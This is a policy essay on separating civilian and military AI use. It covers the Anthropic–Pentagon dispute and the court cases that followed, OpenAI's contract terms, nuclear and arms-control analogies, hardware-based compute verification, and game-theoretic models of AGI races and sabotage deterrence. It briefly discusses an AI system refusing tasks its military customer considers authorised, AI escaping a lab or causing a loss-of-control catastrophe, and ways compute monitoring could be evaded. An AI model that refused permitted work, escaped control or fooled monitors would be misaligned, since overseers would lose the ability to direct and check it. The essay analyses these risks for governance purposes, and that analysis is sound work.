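American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, on looser terms than the public gets. By January 2026 those terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines select and attack targets without human involvement.

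The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or directly see how the Pentagon used its model. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to them. The Pentagon seemed content with the arrangement. It gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it made an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

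That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI site for its staff. The Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping the two limits. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

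In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gave a different reason for each limit. He argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but objected to them for now because current models were too unreliable. Anthropic had offered to help improve them, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

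The government answered that elected leaders and their officers, not a supplier, should choose among lawful operations. Government spokesman Sean Parnell called the request simple common sense, Common Dreams reported. On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that his concerns were understandable but other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.

If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to spy on or sabotage the armed forces. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods for national defence. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

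Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth told defence contractors to stop doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. A letter on 4 March was much narrower. Anthropic read it as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, and offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost during the transition (Amodei, 2026, *Where things stand with the Department of War*). The armed forces kept using Claude in the bombing campaign in Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

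### Two courts disagree

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the ban later that month, and on 27 August she ruled most of it illegal. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic had no secret access to copies of Claude on national-security systems. The Pentagon kept negotiating a contract after the ban, which she thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

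The appeals court in Washington, however, refused in April to suspend the other designation, weighing financial harm to one company against interference with the armed forces during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law applies to a supplier's conduct regardless of its motives. It thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised.

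The government has therefore kept only part of its ban. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but the ruling doesn't bar other federal agencies from using it, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to the rehearing, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

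The courts' findings are easier to reconcile than their verdicts. Lin focused largely on copies of Claude already running on government computers, where Anthropic cannot access them. The appeals court focused on how Anthropic designs Claude, and Anthropic can still train the next version to refuse more requests even if it has no access to old copies. But every large AI company trains its models to refuse some requests. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the appeals court's ruling could presumptively apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

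The Pentagon's best argument is about reliability. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects to the operational uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a serious concern if a model might refuse an order during a battle, but a weaker argument against a clause that the supplier can't enforce.

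The two sides also describe the restrictions differently. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms rule out managing battles and developing weapons. That is much broader than the two limits in the court record. Amodei's February statement even lists operational planning among the armed forces' existing uses of Claude.

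### Mythos on both sides of the wall

During the legal dispute, the use of another model shifted from defence towards attack. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders under Project Glasswing. In a government test, Mythos found flaws in classified American systems, according to an official cited in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026). This use was defensive because the government was testing its own systems.

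The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign networks, reportedly also wanted to use Mythos for attacks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* cites a Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers were working at the agency to adapt the model, and that the ban did not cover this work. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the Pentagon was working with Anthropic's staff while calling the company a security risk in court.

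A person close to the arrangement told the Financial Times that Mythos would help the NSA get into networks in countries such as China and Iran. But nobody has confirmed that the agency has used it in a live operation, and the NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*.

Even if the report is accurate, it doesn't show that Anthropic broke its own rules. The company's military terms already allowed offensive cyber operations, and the limits it defended against the Pentagon concern surveillance of Americans and killing without human involvement. But officials in Beijing were told that Mythos was for defenders and too dangerous for the public, and now they read that American spies may be using it against them. They have little reason to trust the next programme that promises early access only for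 defence.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on 28 February, the day after Trump's order, and added to it on 2 March. The table compares the published terms with those in Anthropic's contract before the dispute.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Uses set out in a special policy, including offensive cyber operations | All lawful purposes |
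| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased personal data |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The model may not direct weapons independently where law or policy requires human control |
| Where the model runs | On partners' platforms, where Anthropic cannot directly see its use | In the cloud, with OpenAI's own safeguards and security-cleared staff |
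| NSA | Reportedly uses Mythos | Excluded unless it signs a new agreement |

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims that these terms protect its limits better than Anthropic's did. OpenAI can run and update classifiers (programs that detect prohibited requests) and end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. OpenAI also opposed the designation of Anthropic and asked the government to offer every AI company the same terms.

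OpenAI has a better way to find out about violations, but its wording on weapons is looser. The Pentagon directive it cites requires testing and senior review of certain autonomous weapons but does not ban them. If the department decided that a weapon needed no human control, the contract's weapons clause might not forbid using OpenAI's model to direct it. OpenAI replies that its contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today. The published text gives the directive's date, January 2023, but no date for "Department policy" in general.

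OpenAI also argues that a model in the cloud cannot power fully autonomous weapons. This is convincing for a drone that must keep attacking after the enemy jams its radio, but less so for a system in which a distant model selects the targets and a simpler program on the drone flies it. The word "intentionally" in the surveillance clause also leaves a gap, since an agency watching foreigners may collect a great deal about Americans without meaning to.

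Competition weakens any supplier's terms. If five companies could supply a model, and each independently had an 80% chance of refusing a particular use, the chance that at least one would agree is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. By May the Pentagon had signed agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. A contract can still give employees a reason to object and a court terms to enforce, but it reliably separates uses only if the seller can see violations, is willing to lose the customer, and has rivals who would insist on the same terms.

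### Atoms for Peace and the Indian test

Governments have tried to keep civilian and military uses apart before, with nuclear technology. In a speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed sharing it for medicine, farming and electricity, under an international agency that would guard against military use. The programme became known as Atoms for Peace. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, and the United States helped many countries train scientists and build research reactors.

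Canada supplied India with a reactor called CIRUS, which started up in 1960, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes, but nobody had the right to inspect the reactor. Indian scientists extracted plutonium from its used fuel and, in May 1974, exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. India called this a peaceful nuclear explosion. The phrase had some basis, because the United States and the Soviet Union had also tested nuclear explosives for digging canals and releasing gas. "Lawful purposes" has the same weakness as "peaceful purposes" if the user decides what the words mean.

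Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on conditions for sales. Inspection also improved. It works fairly well at known reactors because bomb material is physical, so inspectors can count the fuel rods, notice if any are missing and seal the stores. A reactor like CIRUS, which produces about 40 megawatts of heat, makes about 9 kilograms of plutonium a year if it runs for 70% of the year and makes 0.9 grams per megawatt-day (40 × 365 × 0.7 × 0.9). That is enough for at least one bomb.

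When someone copies an AI model, nothing goes missing because the civilian version still works as before, and a thief can carry the copy away on a few disks. Switching a model to military use is also much faster than turning a civilian nuclear programme into a weapon. India needed 14 years from starting the reactor to testing the device, plus a plant to extract the plutonium, while the user of a general model can switch from planning lorry routes to planning an invasion in minutes. Military use of a model is also harder to detect, because an army's fuel schedule looks much like a supermarket's, whereas a nuclear explosion is hard to hide or mistake for something else.

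A seller that keeps its model on its own servers can withdraw a buyer's access, whereas Canada could not take back the CIRUS reactor it had supplied to India. In AI, the closest equivalent to a reactor is the data centre, which is large, expensive and full of chips that few companies can make.

### Putting the state in charge

A government could take over the AI laboratories and decide which uses to allow. That would stop companies racing each other and might make theft harder. The United States did something like this with nuclear energy. From 1947 a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, owned the bomb factories and for several years kept the finished bombs, so that the generals would not control them. It also had to promote peaceful uses, but military orders dominated its work. By 1960 the American arsenal had grown to more than 18,000 bombs.

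State control changes who decides how AI is used, but doesn't by itself keep the uses separate. It also removes a company that might refuse. The Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that a government can get much of this control without owning a laboratory.

Giving defence and attack to separate agencies might help keep them apart. In Britain the National Cyber Security Centre protects networks, but it is part of GCHQ, which also breaks into foreign ones. Germany's equivalent, the BSI, answers to the interior ministry and is separate from the foreign intelligence service. A separate defensive agency has less reason to keep the flaws it finds secret, though it loses easy access to the people who know most about attacks. A similar split for general AI would give the defenders their own budget, their own copy of the model and a duty to report flaws to software makers.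 A determined head of government could still merge the two agencies, and outsiders might not find out.

### Chips that can prove what they ran

Another approach is to build the rules into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by James Petrie and colleagues, proposes giving AI chips a secure processor inside a casing that shows or resists tampering. A guarantee of this kind could work as follows:

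1. The secure processor computes a short fingerprint of the model and program on the chip. Changing either one changes the fingerprint.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the chip's owner cannot read.
3. An inspector checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs, without seeing the model itself.
4. If the program is not on the list, or the chip's licence has run out, the processor can stop the chip.

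A data centre could use this to prove that its safeguards were switched on, or that it had not trained a model above an agreed size. Inspectors would not have to check every chip. If a data centre misuses 1% of its chips, a random check of 300 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99^300). But if it misuses only 10 chips out of 100,000, the same check has a 3% chance. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips running for weeks, while people can do a lot of harm with a finished model running on just a few. Hardware checks are therefore much better at limiting what people build than how they use it.

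A chip's fingerprint can't show what a model is being used for. A supermarket and an army may run the same logistics model, and their chips would then give the same fingerprint. A program could read the requests sent to the model and look for military ones, but no army would let a rival's software read its plans. Many chips already in use have no secure processor, and an owner with years to work on a chip may find a way to break into it.

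Rivals would also have to trust the chip. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained a "back door" for tracking them or shutting them down. Nvidia said they did not. That concern would be much harder to answer if a chip really could be stopped remotely, unless the United States and China had both helped to design the mechanism.

### When arms control has worked

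Treaties are the remaining option, and their record suggests which ones might succeed. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) explains that record with two properties of a technology. The first is how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into the civilian economy and the armed forces, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors might see. Arms control is hardest when the uses look alike and the technology is deeply integrated, because any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also be thorough enough for spying.

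Both problems were smaller for the treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987. It banned ground-launched missiles whose range fell between set limits, and such missiles have no civilian use. American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. They could X-ray containers leaving the factory to make sure the missiles inside were permitted, and didn't have to see how the missiles worked.

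Biological weapons are a much less encouraging example. The 1972 convention bans them but allows research on vaccines, which can involve the same germs and equipment. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme through institutes that appeared to be civilian. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections, partly because it feared they would expose the secrets of its drug companies and biological defences.

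General AI looks more like biology than missiles, because it has many civilian uses and an inspector who examined a model closely enough to rule out military use could learn how to copy it. Governments could instead limit things that are easier to observe, such as the number of chips in a data centre, or ban one narrow use. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither side can inspect the other's command system, so it helps that both want human control anyway.

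### A cartel of suppliers

Vaynman and Volpe have also proposed an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian uses. A cartel is a group of sellers who agree to restrict what they supply. In 2015, Andrew Coe and Vaynman similarly described the system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons as collusion between great powers to keep the bomb from others. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, accepted inspection and got help with civilian nuclear energy in return.

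An AI cartel might offer a comparable bargain. The United States, China and the few companies that make advanced chips could agree to supply civilian AI widely if buyers accept checks on how they use it. They might also restrict some military versions among themselves. It would help that chipmaking is concentrated in Taiwan and the Netherlands, because a buyer who refused the terms would have few other suppliers.

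The members would have to trust each other enough to stay in. Suppose each member gets 10 points a year for keeping the rules, a cheater gets 25 a year until the others discover it, and everyone gets 4 a year after the collapse that follows. Over ten years, an honest member gets 100 points. One that cheats for n years gets 25n + 4(10 − n), which exceeds 100 if n is more than about 2.9. Inspectors who usually find cheating within two years would therefore make cheating worse than keeping the rules. But if a member expects cheating to bring a decisive strategic advantage, the later losses won't deter it, and almost no inspection will be fast enough.

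Open weights are a more immediate problem. If open models are only months behind the best ones, a cartel can restrict the newest systems but not general AI. Middle powers may also resent a cartel that sells them restricted tools and keeps the unrestricted ones for itself. Many countries have made a similar complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the five nuclear states it recognises promised to work towards disarmament and still have their weapons. A cartel would need to offer outsiders something they value, such as guaranteed access that no single member can cut off.

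### Talks and pledges in 2026

Governments have so far agreed to much less than this. According to The Decoder, Trump signed an executive order on voluntary safety testing of new models. On 29 September he signed a White House accord with the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, which had lost its appeal against his government four days earlier. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

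Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. An auditor could still be useful if given the right to examine military contracts and report when a company relaxed its limits. Much of that work is classified, though, so the government would have to let the auditor see it.

The United States and China announced a separate dialogue after a summit between Trump and Xi in September. Washington calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and Beijing calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. It is meant to include a channel for reporting AI incidents, and the two sides planned their next exchange by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). An incident channel is easy to accept because neither side has to open a data centre to inspection or prove what a model is for. It could prevent an accident from looking like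 an attack, which is why the officials in RAND's exercises wanted one, but it doesn't restrict any use of AI.

Talks on autonomous weapons have gone on much longer, beginning in Geneva in 2014 under a UN convention on inhumane weapons. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. The Geneva group had until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to work out the elements of an agreement. Many governments favour banning weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and requiring human control over the rest. But the group decides by consensus, so a single country can block a text, and the United States and Russia have long resisted a new binding treaty.

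Verification would be difficult even if they changed their minds. A drone that needs an operator's permission to fire may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other overnight. Inspectors could examine the code on the day of their visit but would not know what the army planned to install in a war. A treaty could instead require armies to keep records of who approved each strike for investigators to check afterwards, though this would work best for armies that expect to be held accountable in court.

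## How rival states respond: racing, deterrence and preventive attack

Rival governments, like treaty inspectors, can't see what a state plans to do with its AI, so they have to act on what they believe. American leaders began the Manhattan Project largely because they feared that Germany was building an atomic bomb. In 1942 German officials decided against a full-scale bomb programme, but the Americans didn't know this and kept racing to build a bomb first.

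A government that expects a rival to have much better AI soon can speed up its own work, threaten to sabotage the rival's, attack, or offer to slow down if the rival does too. Its choice depends heavily on how bad it thinks losing would be, which depends on what it expects the winner to do with AGI.

### A race worked through

A simple game with invented numbers shows how this works. Two states each decide whether to race towards AGI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 50. If only one races, it wins and gets 100, while the other gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, and the payoffs for winning and losing are the same.

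Racing can also cause a catastrophe, such as loss of control. The probability is 10% if one state races and 30% if both do, because each then takes less care over safety to beat the other. In a catastrophe, each state loses C and neither wins the prize. The table shows one state's expected payoff from each choice.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 50 | −0.1C |
| Race | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1C = 90 − 0.1C | 0.7 × 50 − 0.3C = 35 − 0.3C |

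If the rival holds back, racing is better when 90 − 0.1C > 50, or C < 400. If the rival races, racing is better when 35 − 0.3C > −0.1C, or C < 175.

Therefore, if C is below 175, each state races whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if neither had raced. If C is 100, each gets 5 when both race, but would get 50 if neither did.

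When C is between 175 and 400, each state prefers to do the opposite of the other. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If C is 300, a lone racer gets 60 and the other state gets −30, but each gets −55 if both race. Each state therefore wants to convince the other that it will never back down, for instance by starting data centres too expensive to abandon. If both commit themselves in this way, they both race, which is the worst outcome for each.

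Above 400, both hold back, because the danger outweighs the prize even for a state that could race alone.

The two governments may also disagree about C. If one thinks it is 100 and the other thinks it is 500, the first will race and the second will stay out, because the second expects −115 from racing and −50 from staying out. The government that worries more about catastrophe loses the race, so each has a reason to seem less worried than it is.

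A state's beliefs about the leader's intentions affect the value it assigns to losing. If that value is L instead of 0, joining a race that the rival has already begun is worthwhile when C is below 175 − 2.75L. A state that expects the winner to sell it AGI on fair terms might set L at 40, which lowers the limit on C from 175 to 65. A state that expects the winner to conquer it might set L at −100, which raises the limit to 450.

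If C is 100, a state that expects to become a customer does better by letting the other race (26 versus 19), while a state that expects conquest does much better by racing (−30 versus −100). The leader's real plans could be the same in both cases. Reassurance has limits, because a state whose rival holds back still does better by racing if C is below 400, however kind the winner promises to be.

### How the assumptions change the result

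When C is between 400 and 450 and both states fear conquest, each races if it expects the other to race and holds back if it expects the other to hold back. This is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. An agreement can last because neither side wants to break it as long as it trusts the other to keep it.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the race is a stag hunt if the danger is great enough, meaning that each side prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back. In its model, only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe, so a second racer adds no risk. Restraint can hold once the probability of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the gain from winning and D is the loss in a catastrophe. That threshold is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning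 is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), assumes that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI and that either can go faster by neglecting safety. If either does so, both bear the full expected cost of a catastrophe. If being first is worth 100 more than being second, and going faster raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, racing gains that country 30 on average. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the expected cost of a catastrophe is below 30, but mutual restraint is stable if it is above 30.

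Neither model produces a game of chicken, because in both, a state adds no danger by joining a race its rival has already started. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if joining did add danger. It seems likely to add some, since a system that escapes from the trailing laboratory can also do harm, and a close race leaves both sides less time for testing.

In a version of Abraham and colleagues' model that runs for many rounds, cooperation gets harder as AGI gets closer, which is a reason to negotiate early. AGI may arrive in any round, and countries earn ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. Suppose racing would bring a country a net gain of 20 when AGI arrives, and each country sticks to one pace throughout. If the chance of arrival is 10% a round, restraint is stable only if a country earns about 2.2 more per round from it than from racing. If the chance is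 50%, the country has to earn 20 more.

*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) is much more pessimistic. In its model, two states can each deploy AGI at any time, at a cost of I. The chance π that deployment goes well rises with the time spent on safety research. If it goes well, the first to deploy wins a prize worth V and the follower gets almost nothing. If it goes badly, both are ruined, each losing D. The leader's expected payoff is therefore πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower's is −(1 − π)D.

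The ruin term is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels out when the state compares the two. The state prefers to lead once V is above I/π, however terrible ruin would be. But deployment is worth the risk only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. The "suicide region" lies between these two values, where states deploy even though they expect to lose by it. If π is 80%, I is 10 and D is 200, the region runs from 12.5 to 62.5. When V is 50, the leader expects −10 and the follower expects −40, while both would get 0 if neither deployed.

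Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a state that doesn't strike first usually survives, so a more destructive war makes striking less attractive. The contrast holds only if someone is certain to deploy AGI. If both states might hold back, the ruin term no longer cancels, because it applies only if a state deploys. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could make waiting worthwhile while both states are far from AGI. But once they are close, monitoring could lead a state that sees it is about to lose to rush out an unsafe system.

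States that trust their own safety work more than their rival's have another reason to hurry. If a state thinks its own deployment has an 80% chance of going well and its rival's has 70%, and it rates ruin as 200 points worse than success, going first is worth an extra 20 points to it (0.1 × 200). If an accident then convinces everyone that ruin would be twice as bad, the extra value doubles to 40. Tan therefore doubts that a limited disaster would slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

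One way to change the incentives to race is to share the prize equally, so that neither side has a reason to be first. Another is to make the leader pay for the damage it causes, but if the follower gets nothing, the payment has to equal the damage. No court could collect that much from a superpower, and the worst catastrophes would leave no one alive to enforce payment.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the corner-cutting in more detail in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, teams of differing ability choose how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's choice determines the chance of disaster. Enmity, meaning how much each team minds a rival winning safely, makes disaster more likely, and adding teams can too. More surprisingly, information about the teams' capabilities also raises the risk, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can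 tell how much safety it must sacrifice to overtake.

In a model of a race between two teams that know each other's abilities, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between them. The lead is measured on a scale where 1 is the advantage a team gains by giving up all precautions. If the lead is 0.2, the chance of a safe outcome is 20% when enmity is at its maximum of 1, and 40% when enmity is half as great. Abraham and colleagues point out that the model doesn't explain why the teams invest in the race. But it does suggest that proof of a rival's restraint is safer to share than news of its progress.

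Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds sabotage as an option. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, played once. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each side sabotages the other. Wonder weapons, pre-emptive strikes and repeating the game all make the competition worse, even though repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating later. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, AI that pursues the wrong goals and the spread of AGI to more countries. This is partly consistent with the worked game, in which a larger shared danger can end the race and a larger prize encourages it.

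Human players often race as well. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a war game called Intelligence Rising, which TIME watched 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers play in Paris. The American team cut off all chip exports to China, which raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. The teams distrusted each other and put speed ahead of safety research, until one deployed a system it wasn't sure about and the system wiped out humanity. The game is some evidence that people who have heard that AGI is dangerous may race anyway. Its ending isn't evidence of the danger itself, because the designers had built a high risk of catastrophe into the rules.

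### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that fear of a rival's victory can prevent a race instead of causing one. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that no superpower would let another make a bid for dominance through AI. The other states would be at the winner's mercy if the bid succeeded, and in danger if the winner lost control of the AI. Those states would therefore try to disable the project, perhaps by secretly sabotaging its training runs or, in the extreme, by attacking its data centres. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from making a bid. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutually assured destruction.

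TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* suggests that Washington might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres if China were about to build superintelligence. Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin could be expected to make similar threats against an American project.

The worked game gives a rough idea of how often sabotage must succeed to deter racing. If C is 100, a lone racer expects 80, compared with 50 from mutual restraint. Suppose a sabotaged racer ends up with 20 because it has wasted its investment. Sabotage then has to succeed more than half the time to make racing worse than mutual restraint. If winning is worth 200 instead of 100, it has to succeed more than 80% of the time, so the threat is less likely to deter a state when the prize looks larger.

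#### Whether rivals can see the bid

When a nuclear weapon explodes, everyone knows that a nuclear attack has happened. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence works partly because of this clear red line, and that MAIM has nothing comparable. Companies already use AI to help write the code for its successors, so drawing the line at AI that improves itself would require someone to decide how much help is too much.

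Satellites can reveal a large data centre and roughly how much power it uses, but not whether it is serving customers or training a superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that MAIM's supporters underestimate this difficulty. DeepSeek's progress supports the criticism. In January 2025, the Chinese company released a model that performed about as well as some of OpenAI's best. According to TIME, this overturned a common belief in Washington that the United States had a comfortable lead. A model developed in secret could cause an even greater surprise than this published one.

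False alarms may be as dangerous as missed bids. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of making a real bid in any year, and a spy agency detects 90% of real bids but raises the alarm in 10% of the years without one. Only about a third of its alarms would then be real (0.045/0.14), so a government that acted on every alarm would mostly attack projects that posed no such threat.

Supporters can reply that the leader doesn't know what its rivals have seen, and that this uncertainty may be enough to deter it. But the same uncertainty makes its rivals nervous. A leader gains little by holding back unless it also knows that nobody will attack it by mistake.

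#### Whether sabotage works

The most famous sabotage of a strategic programme is Stuxnet, a computer worm usually attributed to the United States and Israel. It damaged about 1,000 of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium, around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could destroy humanity, also wants to prevent dangerous projects. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that plans of this kind rely on the assumption that states can monitor progress towards superintelligence and stop it before the system is built. That may be harder for software than for centrifuges. If a state keeps copies of its model at six sites, and an attacker has an independent 80% chance of destroying each copy, the attacker destroys all six only about 26% of the time (0.8^6).

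Chips are a better target, since a model can't do much without them and a data centre takes a long time to replace. Sabotage can also be useful without ending a project. If a project loses four months of work to sabotage every year, it takes 36 months instead of 24. This could erase a one-year lead, unless the leader slows its rival just as much.

Defence complicates MAIM much as missile shields complicate nuclear deterrence. A state that used AI to repair flaws in its data centres' software, or that put the most important buildings underground, would have less reason to fear sabotage and be freer to seek dominance.

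#### Whether sabotage stays limited

Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and neither attack led to a war. But neither country had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s, and Soviet officials considered it in 1969. Neither government attacked, probably in part because nobody could predict how the conflict would end.

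Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, worry that an attack on AI might look easier to contain. A government could use a cyberattack or conventional missiles and hope that the victim would rather lose a few data centres than start a nuclear war, which could make the attack more tempting. If each act of sabotage has an independent 3% chance of starting a major war, ten acts have about a 26% chance of starting at least one (1 − 0.97^10).

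Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that powerful states would probably threaten sabotage anyway if they thought a rival's project endangered their survival. They argue that governments can only choose whether to make those threats more stable, for instance by agreeing on what would provoke an attack. This is the most persuasive defence of MAIM, but it mainly supports the theory as a prediction of how states will behave. It doesn't show that the result would be peaceful.

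In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND prefers mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. He wants both countries to get through the transition without either fearing a sudden defeat. Frelinger and Mueller also want to make the AI ecosystem more resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. These measures would be useful even if nobody were seeking dominance. They don't fit easily with MAIM, though, because a state whose AI industry can survive sabotage is harder to deter.

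### How each path looks from outside

A rival's decision to race, threaten or wait depends partly on which path it thinks the leader has chosen. It sees only some of the evidence, and most of that evidence has more than one explanation.

| Programme | What a rival can see | What it may fear | What might reassure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Products, prices and test results | The company keeps a better model for itself or its government | Prompt release of the best models and secure supply contracts |
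| Military | Budgets, new buildings and some weapons | The state is preparing a disarming attack | Limits on weapons that the rival can count |
| Defensive | Patches, vaccines and shared warnings | The state keeps some discoveries for attack, or wants protection before it attacks | Publication of the results and help for the rival's own defenders |

A commercial programme is the easiest to observe, because a rival can buy the product and test it. A rival can also learn from a sudden halt in publication. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He suspected that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. If a leading AI company stopped releasing its best models, Beijing might suspect the same, even if the company had stopped because the models were unsafe.

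Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and largely separate from the rest of the economy. This would make a ban on such projects much easier to check than a ban on military use. Their argument works well for a secret government laboratory, but less well for a company that uses the same engineers and data centres to sell AI office assistants, which is closer to how firms have developed AI so far. An agreement could require such a company to separate the two activities, but that would cost it money and slow it down.

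Defensive programmes don't automatically reassure rivals either. Peaceful and aggressive governments would both want to repair their own power grids, so a rival learns little from the repairs. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 20% chance that the leading state wants to dominate it. If 90% of peaceful governments and 80% of aggressive ones would launch a repair programme, the rival should lower its estimate only to about 18% after seeing one.

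If the leading state gives up something it would need for an attack, that is much better evidence of its intentions than the label on its programme. If 50% of peaceful governments would let the rival's inspectors into their largest data centres, but only 5% of aggressive ones would, such an invitation lowers the estimated probability that the leading state is aggressive from 20% to about 2%.

### A democratic lead or mutual restraint

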